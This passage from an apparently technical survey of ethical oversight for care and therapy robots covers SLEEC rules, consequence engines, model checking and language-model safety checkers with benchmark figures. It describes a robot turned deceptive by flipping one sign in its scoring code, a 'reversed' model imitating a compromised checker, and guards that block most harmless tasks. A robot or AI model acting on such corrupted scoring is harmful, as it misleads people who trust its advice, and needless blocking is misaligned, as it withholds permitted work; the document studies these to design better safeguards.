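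The method also takes more work than using a single number, because three levels for each of four inputs give 81 combinations, and someone has to assign a level of distress to each. The inputs are also ambiguous, since a fast pulse and a raised temperature may come from distress, fever or exercise. Assadi and Inverardi worked through one example and did not try the method on patients.

### What 750 matching tests prove

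De Sanctis and colleagues tested SLEEC@run.time by generating 750 cases with random values for the conditions in the nine rules. For each case they worked out which obligations the rules required. The system returned the expected obligations in all 750.

This is good evidence that the program follows the rules, but not that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same rules. The random values very probably included the case of the patient who finished the set and has a physical problem, and the test would have counted "show the next exercise" as correct there.

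Rule S1 appears to contain a wording error. In the published table, the robot asks a privacy-minded patient in a warm room for permission to keep the door open, unless it has not asked, in which case it does nothing. Read literally, the rule prevents the robot from ever asking for the first time. A program that followed this wording exactly would still match the expected answers.

De Sanctis and colleagues call a state "ethics-respectful" if no rule applies in it. This definition and their result both assume that the rule set is complete for the people and setting concerned. They list an incomplete set among the ways a system can come to behave unacceptably, and they name it as a threat to their study. Under their definition, a patient resting between two exercises puts the system in an "ethics-critical" state, because the default clause of S2 applies. These terms describe whether the robot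 has an obligation to carry out, and a state without one can still be bad for the patient.

The tests also left out perception. The conditions came from a test program on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled research robot, while the rule software ran on a workstation connected by Wi-Fi. A robot relying on its own sensors could miscount repetitions or miss a wince, and SLEEC@run.time would then apply its rules to incorrect information.

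The rule check took 76 milliseconds on average, 93 or less in 99% of cases, and never more than 104. That is easily fast enough for rules about exercise, meals and data.

To find out how the delay grows, the team generated 110 artificial rule sets with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule, and ran 50 tests on each. The rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses made it take about four times as long. For a set of 15 rules with 20 clauses each, the running time stayed below 300 milliseconds. The engine was much faster on sets about the size of those people have written, averaging 3 milliseconds for a set close in size to the rehabilitation rules and 15 milliseconds for one close in size to a published set for self-driving cars.

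Finally, De Sanctis and colleagues connected the software to ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics, and tried only rule S2. The robot showed an exercise on its screen and, when the conditions called for it, asked the user whether to rest, stop or continue. The prototype did not yet implement time limits, so it could not apply the one-minute rest in the default rule. The trial shows that the software can drive a real social robot, but not how patients respond to one that follows these rules.

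### Rules from therapy and rules from cases

Ethical limits can also be built into a social robot without SLEEC rules. Arkin's health care governor has rules for only the relationship between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (2017), Jaeeun Shim and Ronald Arkin write that it is meant to protect the dignity of both people. The robot intervenes only when the conversation crosses a boundary.

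The rules cover so few situations that people who know the therapy can review every rule. The robot also needs to recognise only a few signals, and a raised voice is easier to detect than a loss of dignity. But a raised voice is an imperfect proxy, because a caregiver may speak loudly to someone who is hard of hearing or humiliate a patient quietly. The SLEEC method would handle the first case with a hedge clause, if the robot could tell that the patient was hard of hearing. The second would need a separate rule and a robot that understood what people were saying.

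Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had a program learn an ethical principle from ethicists' judgements. In *Machine Ethics: Creating an Ethical Intelligent Agent* (2007), they start with a patient who refuses treatment. A health worker can accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score for how well it meets each of three duties, which are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The scores run from −2 for a serious violation of the duty to +2 for fully satisfying it.

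This type of dilemma had 18 possible combinations of scores. The Andersons gave the program four of them, along with the option that ethicists considered right in each. The program then searched for a general principle that fitted all four. The principle it found was that the health worker should challenge the patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or mean a severe loss of benefit. Ethicists agreed with the program's answers in the other 14 combinations.

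The Andersons used the principle in a system that reminds older people to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of each dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest benefit it could bring, and how quickly each would take effect. The system uses this information to calculate how the scores change over time. If a patient refuses a dose, it can accept the refusal for a while, remind the patient again later, and notify the doctor once the harm or the lost benefit becomes serious enough. It might notify the doctor within hours about a missed heart drug but never about a missed vitamin tablet. In *Robot Be Good* (2010), they describe a NAO robot that brings the medicine, talks to the patient and can email the doctor.

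Learning from cases has an advantage over writing rules by hand because the ethicists only have to say which option is right in a few clear cases, and the principle extends their judgement to combinations they did not consider. People can also read the principle, which would be harder with a neural network. But people had chosen the program's three duties, and it could not discover a fourth, such as privacy, even if the email to the doctor revealed something that the patient wanted to keep secret.

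The method also gives no guidance in disputed cases, because the Andersons wanted a machine to act only where ethicists agree. A doctor still has to estimate the harm and benefit of every dose. If a patient refuses a tablet because it makes them dizzy, the system keeps using the doctor's original estimate until someone changes it.

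## Predicting the consequences of an action before choosing it

A consequence engine estimates the harm of each candidate action while the robot is running, by simulating the action before the robot takes it. The Andersons' reminder system can judge how serious a refused tablet is only because a doctor has already estimated the harm of missing it. Nobody enters such an estimate for a person about to walk onto a wet floor, and a SLEEC rule covers that case only if someone thought of it beforehand. Alan Winfield and co-workers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory have built consequence engines into small wheeled robots and NAO humanoids.

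### One cycle of the engine

Winfield and Blackmore (2022), in *Experiments in artificial culture*, describe a simulator with three parts: a model of the world, a model of the robot and an exact copy of the robot's controller. The engine runs beside the real controller and repeats five steps:

1. A tracking system copies the current positions and headings of the robot, the people and the objects into the simulator.
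2. The software generates candidate actions, such as points on the floor to which the robot could move.
3. The simulator runs each candidate forward in time and moves the people as well as the robot.
4. An evaluator scores the danger of each outcome, separately for the robot and for the people.
5. A layer of safety and ethical logic compares the scores and passes the result to the robot's ordinary action selection.

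The engine typically tests about 30 actions, simulating 10 seconds ahead for each, and repeats this every 0.5 seconds. The simulator used in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing covered about 300 seconds of simulated events, or 30 runs of 10 seconds. Looking 20 seconds ahead in the same half second would have cut the number of actions to 15.

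One example of the scoring involves a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions. An outcome scores 0 if it is safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot, *r* | Danger to person, *h* | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
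| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls |

The selection rule has two cases:

If *h*(*a*) is the same for every action *a*, choose the actions that are safe for the robot.

Otherwise, choose the actions with the lowest *h*(*a*).

Here the values of *h* differ, so the second case applies. The robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, keeping them from reaching the hole. If the person were safe whatever the robot did, the first case would apply and the robot could stand still or go left.

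The rule never adds the two columns. In this example, adding them would lead to the same choice, because the collision has the lowest total, 8. But if a collision scored 6 for each party, its total would be 12, compared with 10 for standing still, and a robot that added the scores would let the person fall.

If two actions are equally good for the person, the rule's second case allows both, even if one of them destroys the robot. The 2015 version of the engine fixes this by filtering actions first by their outcomes for people and then by their outcomes for the robot.

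### Robots standing in for people

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole, a square with 60-centimetre sides, existed only in software. One e-puck had the engine and a goal on the far side of the hole. A second e-puck stood in for a person. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it swerved away from obstacles, so the first robot could rescue it by getting in its way.

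Without the second e-puck, the robot with the engine always went around the hole and reached its goal. When the second e-puck was present as a stand-in, the robot left its path to intercept it and then continued to the goal. This worked in every run.

The third trial had two stand-ins, which started at equal distances from the hole. According to Winfield's blog, the robot saved one stand-in in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. Videos of the failures showed the robot setting off towards one stand-in, then turning back when the engine detected the danger to the other. By the time it had changed direction, it could reach neither. It did better when small differences in starting time or position made the engine detect one danger clearly before the other.

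The engine switches back and forth between actions because it does not store its last choice and starts each cycle from the latest positions. This helps correct errors, since a wrong prediction lasts only half a second, but it also means that the robot can abandon a rescue that is going well.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing which of the two to save because they thought ethicists should write it. That is a good reason not to rank one person above another, but a weaker reason to have no tie-break at all. A robot could pick one at random and stick with the choice, which would treat both equally and probably save at least one of them in most runs.

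The problem came back when the team repeated the dilemma with NAO robots. In three of five trials, the robot started towards one stand-in and then switched to the other. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, calls the robot "pathologically indecisive". The code was the same as in the experiments with one stand-in, which suggests that the 0.2 margin Vanderelst and Winfield required before enforcing an option does not prevent such switching. One option can score higher than the other by more than the margin, and a few cycles later the reverse can be true. A care robot would face a similar problem if two patients called for help at once.

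### Orders, warnings and what the person knows

In their 2017 experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield gave the NAO robot four assumptions about the "human", played by a second NAO:

- It walks in a straight line to its goal, which the software infers from the direction of its gaze.
- It is less safe the closer it gets to the dangerous location.
- It stops when it comes within half a metre of the robot.
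- It prefers the robot to follow its orders.

The engine converts the predicted final distance *d* from the dangerous location, in metres, into a safety score between 0 and 1:

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The safety score is 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50. If the human's score is above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 centimetres, the engine ranks the options by the robot's safety and by whether it has obeyed its orders. Otherwise, it ranks them only by the human's safety.

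The team ran four experiments with the same code and changed only the goals, the orders and the location that counted as dangerous.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| The robot's own goal is dangerous and nobody has given an order | Went to the safe location instead |
| The human orders the robot to the dangerous location | Obeyed |
| The human walks towards danger | Intercepted the human, then went to its own goal |
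| The human walks towards danger after ordering the robot elsewhere | Intercepted the human, then carried out the order |

These priorities come from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which a robot must protect people first, obey them second and protect itself third. Vanderelst and Winfield used the laws as a convenient ethical code for testing and did not endorse them. The second experiment shows why they would be a poor choice for a therapy robot. A child could order the robot to walk off the edge of a table, and it would obey as long as the engine predicted no harm to a person.

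The robot also treats anyone who heads for danger as unaware of it. Winfield describes an extension that drops this assumption. The robot calls out "danger!", and if the stand-in answers "ok, understood", the software changes its model of the stand-in from "irresponsible" to "responsible". The robot therefore lets the stand-in walk on, even though the predicted path is the same as before.

Dennis and Fisher give an example of the same idea. A support robot in a smoker's home could check that the person knows the risks and, if so, let them smoke without interfering.

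A spoken "ok" is weak evidence that someone has understood a warning, especially from a three-year-old or a person with dementia. Designers would have to decide whose answer counts. The person also keeps walking during the exchange, so the robot must either call out early or move into position while it waits for an answer.

Two other experiments concern people who are moving around the robot but are in no danger. In the first, a robot with the engine travelled along a corridor where five other robots moved about, avoiding only obstacles. It took a slightly longer path than a robot that only reacted to obstacles, but the chance of another robot coming inside its safety distance fell to zero.

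In the second, two robots with the engine approached each other, and each predicted that the other would keep going straight. They passed without trouble in four of five runs. In the other, both turned the same way at the same moment and briefly blocked each other, as people sometimes do on a pavement. People also anticipate what a robot will do, so a model that treats them as objects moving in straight lines will sometimes cause the conflict it is meant to avoid.

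### One changed line of code

An engine that can predict which actions will help someone can also predict which will harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. They used two buttons on the floor instead of cups. One NAO robot played the human, who did not know which button was correct, and another played an assistant that did.

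The assistant extrapolated the human's movement to predict which button the human would reach. It then compared five options: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. The simulator assumed that the human would always follow the assistant's pointing. For each option, the engine calculated a score for the human, *q*_h, and one for the assistant, *q*_e. It used the same curve as before, but *d* was now the predicted final distance from the wrong button.

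Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that combined the two scores into the value the robot maximised.

| Version | Value maximised | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the human switches |
| Competitive | *q*_e | Goes to the correct button and blocks the human | Goes to the correct button and leaves the human to lose |
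| Aggressive | −*q*_h | Points to the wrong button, and the human switches | Does nothing |

The aggressive version differs from the ethical one by a minus sign. The robot gains nothing from it, and it works only because the human trusts the robot's advice.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider three ways a robot with ethical rules could come to behave unethically outside the laboratory. A manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits its customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter the rules. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss removing adjustable settings, encrypting the rules, and having the robot verify them with a secure server, but they expect determined attackers to steal the keys. They conclude that the risk raises "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

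The experiment supports part of this conclusion. It shows that the ability to predict what people will do serves any purpose equally well, and that the line of code that scores the outcomes needs as much protection as the motor controls. It does not show how easily an outsider could change that line, because the researchers edited their own program.

Leaving out ethical rules does not necessarily make a robot safer. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can attack any robot, but they argue that explicit ethical rules make the attack much easier by concentrating control of the robot's behaviour in a few lines of code. However, the robot in the corridor used the same kind of prediction only to protect itself, and an attacker who reached its code could add a harmful scoring rule almost as easily as change an ethical one. To remove this risk, designers would have to leave out the prediction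 too, and the robot would then lose the benefit it had in the corridor.

A better precaution is to limit what a corrupted engine can do. A separate component could enforce one fixed rule, that the assistant must never point to a button it knows to be wrong. An attacker would then have to alter both the engine and this component to produce the deception, though a corrupted engine could still make the robot block the human's way.

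### What model checking has proved

A reversed sign could also be an ordinary programming mistake, which software can search for systematically. Model checking, which ETHAN's developers used, is well suited to this because the selection rule is small.

Dennis and colleagues first rebuilt the scene with the hole as a five-by-five grid. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two simulated humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human never falls in. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human.

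A probabilistic model checker then calculated how often each human fell. The first never fell, and the second fell in about 72% of cases. This happened because the robot always began by moving to the same far corner, although other squares were equally close to its goal, and from that corner the hole was between it and the second human. This tie-break unintentionally favoured the rescue of the first human, although it looked like a detail of navigation.

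Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without using a particular scene. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. In all 65,536 cases, the engine chose an action that let the human fall only if every other action did too. The aggressive robot's scoring rule would fail a test like this.

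The proof is correct for the cases that the test can generate, in which each action can have each outcome at most once. It doesn't cover cases where the same outcome could happen to several people. The engine adds up the scores of everyone present, and with the danger values from 2014, three low-speed collisions total 12 and one fall into the hole totals 10. The engine would then let one person fall to their death rather than have the robot bump into three others.

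Later work separated the numerical measurements from the decision-making, which is the part that needs to be proved correct. In the ethical layer that Bremner and colleagues built, the simulator measures each option, for instance by how close it leaves the human to danger. A separate decision module then compares the options law by law, using logical rules instead of a weighted sum. The layer also logs the options, their measurements and the rule that decided between them, so an investigator can reconstruct each choice.

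For each pair of options and each law, the model checker tries all three possibilities: the first option is better, the second is better, or they are equal. It therefore needs no distances. Dennis and Fisher (2024) report in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that, with two or three options, the robot chose one that broke Asimov's third law only because all the others broke the first or second.

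Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that it chooses correctly given what it believes. They checked a model that software had generated from their Python program, rather than the program itself, and recommend a tool that checks Python directly for full assurance.

The proof does not cover the thresholds either. In the experiments, danger began 1 metre from an object, and the module treated options as equally safe for the human if they kept the human more than 1.5 metres from it. The extra half metre allowed for errors in the simulation. With a threshold of 0.5 metres, the proof would still hold, but the robot could treat a spot 0.6 metres from the object as safe.

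Dennis and Fisher add that an ethical theory can itself produce absurd results when a program applies it exactly. Their example is a smart home that uses the principle of double effect from Catholic theology, which permits an action with good and bad effects only under several conditions. One condition is that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one.

The program gave people's safety a value of +10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, for the electricity they use. When a fire broke out at night, people needed the lights on to see their way out. The principle prohibited using this slightly bad effect as a means to the good one, even though the total value was +9, so the house did not evacuate people.

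Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house always evacuates its occupants in a fire. The check exposed a problem, because the system treated the electricity used by the lights as a means to the evacuation. Checks against concrete scenarios like this are valuable because people who read and approve the values would probably miss the problem. The researchers who built the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights.

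### What the simulator leaves out

The models of people are very simple and assume movement in a straight line. That is good enough for an e-puck that moves 70 centimetres in 10 seconds, but if a person walking at 1.6 metres per second turns by 20 degrees, the prediction is wrong by about 1.1 metres after two seconds. Frequent updates help, but the robot still loses the time it spent moving to the wrong place. The rescues also worked because the stand-ins automatically stopped or swerved, whereas a toddler might run into the robot or climb over it. None of these experiments used a real person instead of a stand-in.

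The engine also does not detect dangers itself. The experimenters specified where the hole was, or which of two tables was dangerous. A hospital robot would need some other way to recognise a wet floor or a hot drink before it could simulate someone encountering it.

Almost all the harm in these experiments is physical, and physical outcomes are the easiest to simulate. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation is not an effective way to establish risks to a person's autonomy. They think it might be able to trace how private information spreads on social media, but probably not within a small group such as a family and its health workers. Vanderelst and Winfield are more optimistic, suggesting that a simulator could also predict emotions and that the model of the person needs to be only as complex as the robot and its task. A therapy robot that can do little more than prompt, praise and wait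 would then need only a model of how children respond to those actions. That model would still be much harder to build than one that predicts where someone will walk, because a child's distress has no position or speed that a camera can measure.

The short prediction horizon is another limit. A child who has refused to play may not become upset until several minutes and several prompts later, but the e-puck engine simulated only 10 seconds ahead. The version that Dennis and colleagues verified evaluates one action at a time, so the robot can make a harmless move into a position from which every next move is harmful. Simulating sequences of actions would help, but the number of runs grows quickly. Three options at each of five steps make 243 sequences, about eight times as many as the e-puck engine could test in one cycle. A short horizon also favours actions that avoid distress now over actions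 that benefit the person later.

Predicting further ahead would not change the kind of ethics the score represents. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper comments that the robot implements consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. Reilly-Cooper thinks any plausible moral theory must give some weight to consequences, so the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration but cannot choose the right action overall. Suppose a robot keeps a child away from the stairs by saying that a monster lives there. Both stay safe, so the engine gives the lie a perfect score. The designers would need a separate rule against deception that applies before the engine compares outcomes.

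A learned world model could replace some of the handwritten assumptions. This is a neural network trained on recordings or simulations to predict the consequences of an action. Sun and colleagues' stopping monitor does this for a single outcome. Just as that monitor became less reliable on floors with more grip, a network trained on adults' movements could be wrong about children. It would also need examples of the outcomes it is meant to prevent, and it would be unethical to frighten children to collect them.

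Replacing the predictor with a neural network would not invalidate the proof for the decision module. The proof already covers every possible prediction, so the module would still choose correctly based on the network's predictions. But engineers could no longer read the assumptions about people as a list of four sentences. They would have to test the network to find out when its predictions are wrong.

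## Using language and vision models to judge a planned action

A consequence engine or a set of SLEEC rules would stop a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove only if somebody had thought of toys and stoves beforehand. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text, might stop the robot without that preparation, because its training data contained a great deal about both. Some designers now use such a model as all or part of the oversight component.

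### What goes in and what comes out

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe a checker that sends the model a camera image, a list of rules in ordinary language, a sentence about the robot's situation and the proposed instruction. It then asks whether the instruction violates the rules. In one example, the robot is a chef with a customer waiting, and the instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model returned:

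- a verdict, that the instruction violates the rules
- a reason, that an unattended lit stove is a fire hazard
- a replacement, to turn off the stove before leaving
- the number of the rule it had applied, which requires the robot to deal with potential hazards

The software can also turn the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false" into a violation score. In a live test over a video call, the score was 0% for cutting a banana with a knife and 92% for using the knife on a hand. A robot could decide for itself when the score is very low or very high, and ask a person about scores in between.

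SLEEC@run.time needs a number such as 26 °C before it can apply "too warm". The model applied "potential hazards" to a stove without a threshold or a list of hazards. But it interprets the words anew each time, so nobody can predict its answer from the rule alone, and no model checker can cover every case in advance. Elsewhere in the live test, the model judged that cutting the banana would break a rule protecting fragile items. It also judged against cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana as a failure of common sense but the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

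### How a robot constitution grows

The list of rules in such a request is called a robot constitution. Sermanet and colleagues recall that roboticists in 2009 dismissed the idea of programming Asimov's laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" With a language model, the software only has to put the rules in front of each request.

People can write the rules themselves, but Sermanet and colleagues generated most of theirs from pictures:

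1. They took ordinary images of homes and offices from cameras on robots and on people's heads.
2. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
3. The model invented several situations for the new picture and, for each, instructions with good, neutral and bad results.
4. It wrote rules that would prevent the bad results.

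The rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being" came from a picture to which a chainsaw had been added. Such invented situations matter because the same instruction can be right for one robot and wrong for another. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg suits a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the table.

This process produces thousands of overlapping rules. The software merges them into a constitution, adding a rule only if the constitution does not already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. For each rule, a language model then invents a situation in which following it would go wrong and amends the rule to handle that situation, repeating this until it finds no more. Asimov's first law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from operating, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise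 harm.

An amendment does the same job as a hedge clause, but amendments lengthen the text quickly. One set of 128 merged rules grew from 12,520 characters to 297,982, or roughly 50,000 words, after ten rounds of amendment. The amended rules also became more general and more alike. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it, but few therapists could check a text of that length. They leave a full search for conflicts between rules to future work, though the tool that Feng, Townsend and colleagues built for SLEEC rules already does much of this.

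### How much a constitution helps

To test constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built ASIMOV, a benchmark of instructions that people had labelled as undesirable or not. A constitution's score is the share of labels that the model's verdicts match. They tried 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro and scored each twice. The second time, they reversed what the model treated as good and bad but still required it to follow the constitution. This imitates a compromised model, much as the minus sign did in Vanderelst and Winfield's shell game.

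| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal model | Reversed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

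Sermanet and colleagues report a best result of 84.3%, which is the average of the two scores in the last row. For a model that works normally, the longest constitution added only about four points, and the two lines about a good person did slightly better. The four points may overstate the constitution's effect, because without one the researchers had to ask a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. They also picked the winner from 339 candidates scored on the same questions.

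The benefit is much larger for the reversed model, whose score rose from 33.6% to 80.9%. Specific rules work best for this model. For example, a rule against leaving a fenced area doesn't depend on an idea of good or bad, so reversing that idea hardly affects it. The rules from science fiction did almost as well as the longest text at a seventeenth of its length, so the content of the rules matters more than their length.

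Sermanet and colleagues propose running the constitution on a separate, protected model between the robot's main model and its body, the same position as an ethical governor. They tested only the second model's check, on seven driving situations in which the main model had already produced a dangerous command. The second model caught five of the seven without a constitution or special instructions, and all seven when given a set of 24 rules that had been amended twice. With only seven situations, each one changes the detection rate by 14 percentage points. The wording of a request can change whether a model refuses it, which is another reason to separate the checker from the model that takes the requests.

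### Technical limits in a picture

A general model can also receive the robot's technical limits as text. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using a second version of the ASIMOV benchmark. In one task, the model receives a picture and a set of limits: each of the robot's arms can lift 10 kilograms, heavier objects need both arms, and no object may exceed 20 kilograms. The model has to point to the objects that meet these limits, and its answer fails if any point lands on a forbidden object.

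The models failed in between 38.6% and 75% of the 164 cases. Many of the leading models' errors involved the shape and type of the gripper, for example when an object would swing out of a simple clamp because its weight was off-centre. The models are more useful for estimating a value that the robot's sensors don't provide, such as the weight of a box, which ordinary code can then compare with the limit.

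The models were better at recognising danger in text than at recognising it in video or judging how to respond. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios based on hospital injury reports. An oversight component also has to judge how a proposed action would change the risk, and the best models reached 74% on this task. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower.

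Jindal and colleagues also asked models to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury in each video. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A person can walk more than a metre in that time, so such a model should not determine when the arm stops.

Training reduced failures to respect the robot's limits. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples of a fixed routine: list every object in the picture, mark each as allowed or not, then point only to the allowed ones. They then trained it further, penalizing it each time it pointed to a forbidden object. The resulting model broke the limits less often than any other they tested, and its written reasoning was half as long. The routine also makes the model's judgement easier to check, because a person can see which object it marked wrongly.

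Newer models have since replaced those in the test. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), published in July 2026, announced a system in which one model plans and talks with people while another converts its instructions into movement. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Asking for help when uncertain is similar to the internal alarm that DREAM specified but never built. Parada also reports that the planning model is better at detecting people nearby and can stop the robot safely when someone comes too close.

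Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the planning model, reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring people. It also prohibits using the model for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A clinic therefore could not rely on the model as the safety check for a therapy robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, adds that ASIMOV-Agentic measures a model's behaviour under test conditions and does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

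### Turning the judgement into code

A model's written verdict is hard to verify, so some designers have the model write a small program instead and let an ordinary interpreter run it. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes such a guard, which makes two checks on each action the robot proposes.

The forward check concerns the present situation. Suppose the robot is about to turn on a microwave. The guard lists the visible objects and their properties, then retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier ones. Using these cases as examples, the model writes a reason and one or more logical tests, such as whether there is a metal fork inside. The tests run in Python, and the guard blocks the action if any of them detects a risk.

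The backward check concerns the order of actions. At the start of a task, the model reads the instruction and writes timing rules. Each rule requires one action to come before another, to follow it within a set number of steps, or to follow it immediately. For example, the robot must turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot breaks a rule, the guard inserts the missing action and then lets the original plan continue.

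The main test used tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of simulated housework, and three planning programs built on the model GPT-4o. Some tasks were harmful, such as pouring water on a laptop, and others were harmless. The test compared the guard with four others. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge each action, Poex adds safety rules to the planner's instructions, AgentSpec runs rules that people wrote, and GuardAgent was developed for software agents that work on computers. The figures are averages over the three planners.

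| Guard | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| Poex | 74.9% | 39.1% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

RoboSafe prevented about 94% of the harmful tasks that the planners would otherwise have carried out, but it also blocked about 7% of harmless tasks. ThinkSafe prevented almost as many harmful tasks but blocked about three quarters of the harmless ones, so a child would soon lose interest in a robot that used it.

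RoboSafe was less effective on long tasks where the danger came from the order of the steps. It raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 36.7%, while the other guards stayed near or below 10%. The only tests outside the simulator were two demonstrations with a small robot arm, in which RoboSafe stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden block onto a figure lying below.

Running code makes the last step of the check reliable, but the model still decides what to test. RoboSafe adds a new case to its memory if the code runs without errors, even though the code can still test for the wrong thing. A mistaken test could then serve as an example for later ones. The reported delay of about 0.02 seconds per action probably covers running the code but not the model call that writes it.

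The timing rules could be useful in therapy. For example, a rule might require the robot to check that the child still wants to play before it repeats a prompt. However, the robot's own actions trigger these rules, so a child's refusal could not trigger one directly.

### Checking a whole plan before it starts

RoboSafe examines a plan as the robot carries it out. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge the complete plan before the robot starts, using the instruction, the list of steps and one picture of the room. In their example, a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe in the picture because the burner is still off, but together they could start a fire.

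Chen and colleagues generated tasks for 28 kinds of scene and 12 kinds of hazard, and used six planning models to write the plans. Three AI judges voted on whether each plan was safe. Human experts then reviewed every plan in the test set and removed wrong or doubtful labels. To make the checker small enough for a robot, the team trained a large model on the data, then used it to train a model with 2 billion parameters. The small model outputs its verdict before its explanation, so the robot does not have to wait for both.

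The test set has 1,992 plans, half safe and half unsafe. Chen and colleagues report accuracy and F1, a score lowered by both missed dangers and false alarms. Because the halves are equal, readers can calculate from these scores how many unsafe plans each checker caught and how many safe ones it flagged.

| Checker | Unsafe plans caught | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard, 2 billion parameters | 87% | 13% |
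| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 82% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 9% |
| EMBGuard, one step at a time | 87% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19% | 5% |

Llama Guard 4 did badly because it is designed to detect harmful text and images, and a plan to put napkins beside a stove contains neither. EMBGuard flagged as many unsafe plans as PlanGuard but also rejected most of the safe ones. It judges each step separately and rejects the plan if any step seems risky, so longer plans are more likely to cause false alarms.

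The comparison favours PlanGuard because it was trained on plans of the same kind as those in the test. Its lead over the general models was smaller for types of hazard that were absent from its training data. Chen and colleagues also wrote 100 especially difficult plans, in which every unsafe plan consisted of steps that were safe on their own. PlanGuard caught 44 of the 50 unsafe plans when given the whole plan and 30 when it checked the steps one by one. With the whole plan, it also flagged 27 of the 50 safe plans as unsafe.

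False alarms would matter more in a clinic than in this test, because most of what a therapy robot plans is harmless. If one plan in a hundred were unsafe, then out of 1,000 plans PlanGuard would catch about 9 of the 10 unsafe ones and flag about 130 of the 990 safe ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

### A learned score with a threshold

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, set out to combine a learned judgement with symbolic rules. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the ETHICS dataset, which contains short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The model reads a description of the robot's task and estimates the probability *p* that it is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

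R = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − max(*p*, 1 − *p*)) + 0.2 Var(*p*, 1 − *p*)

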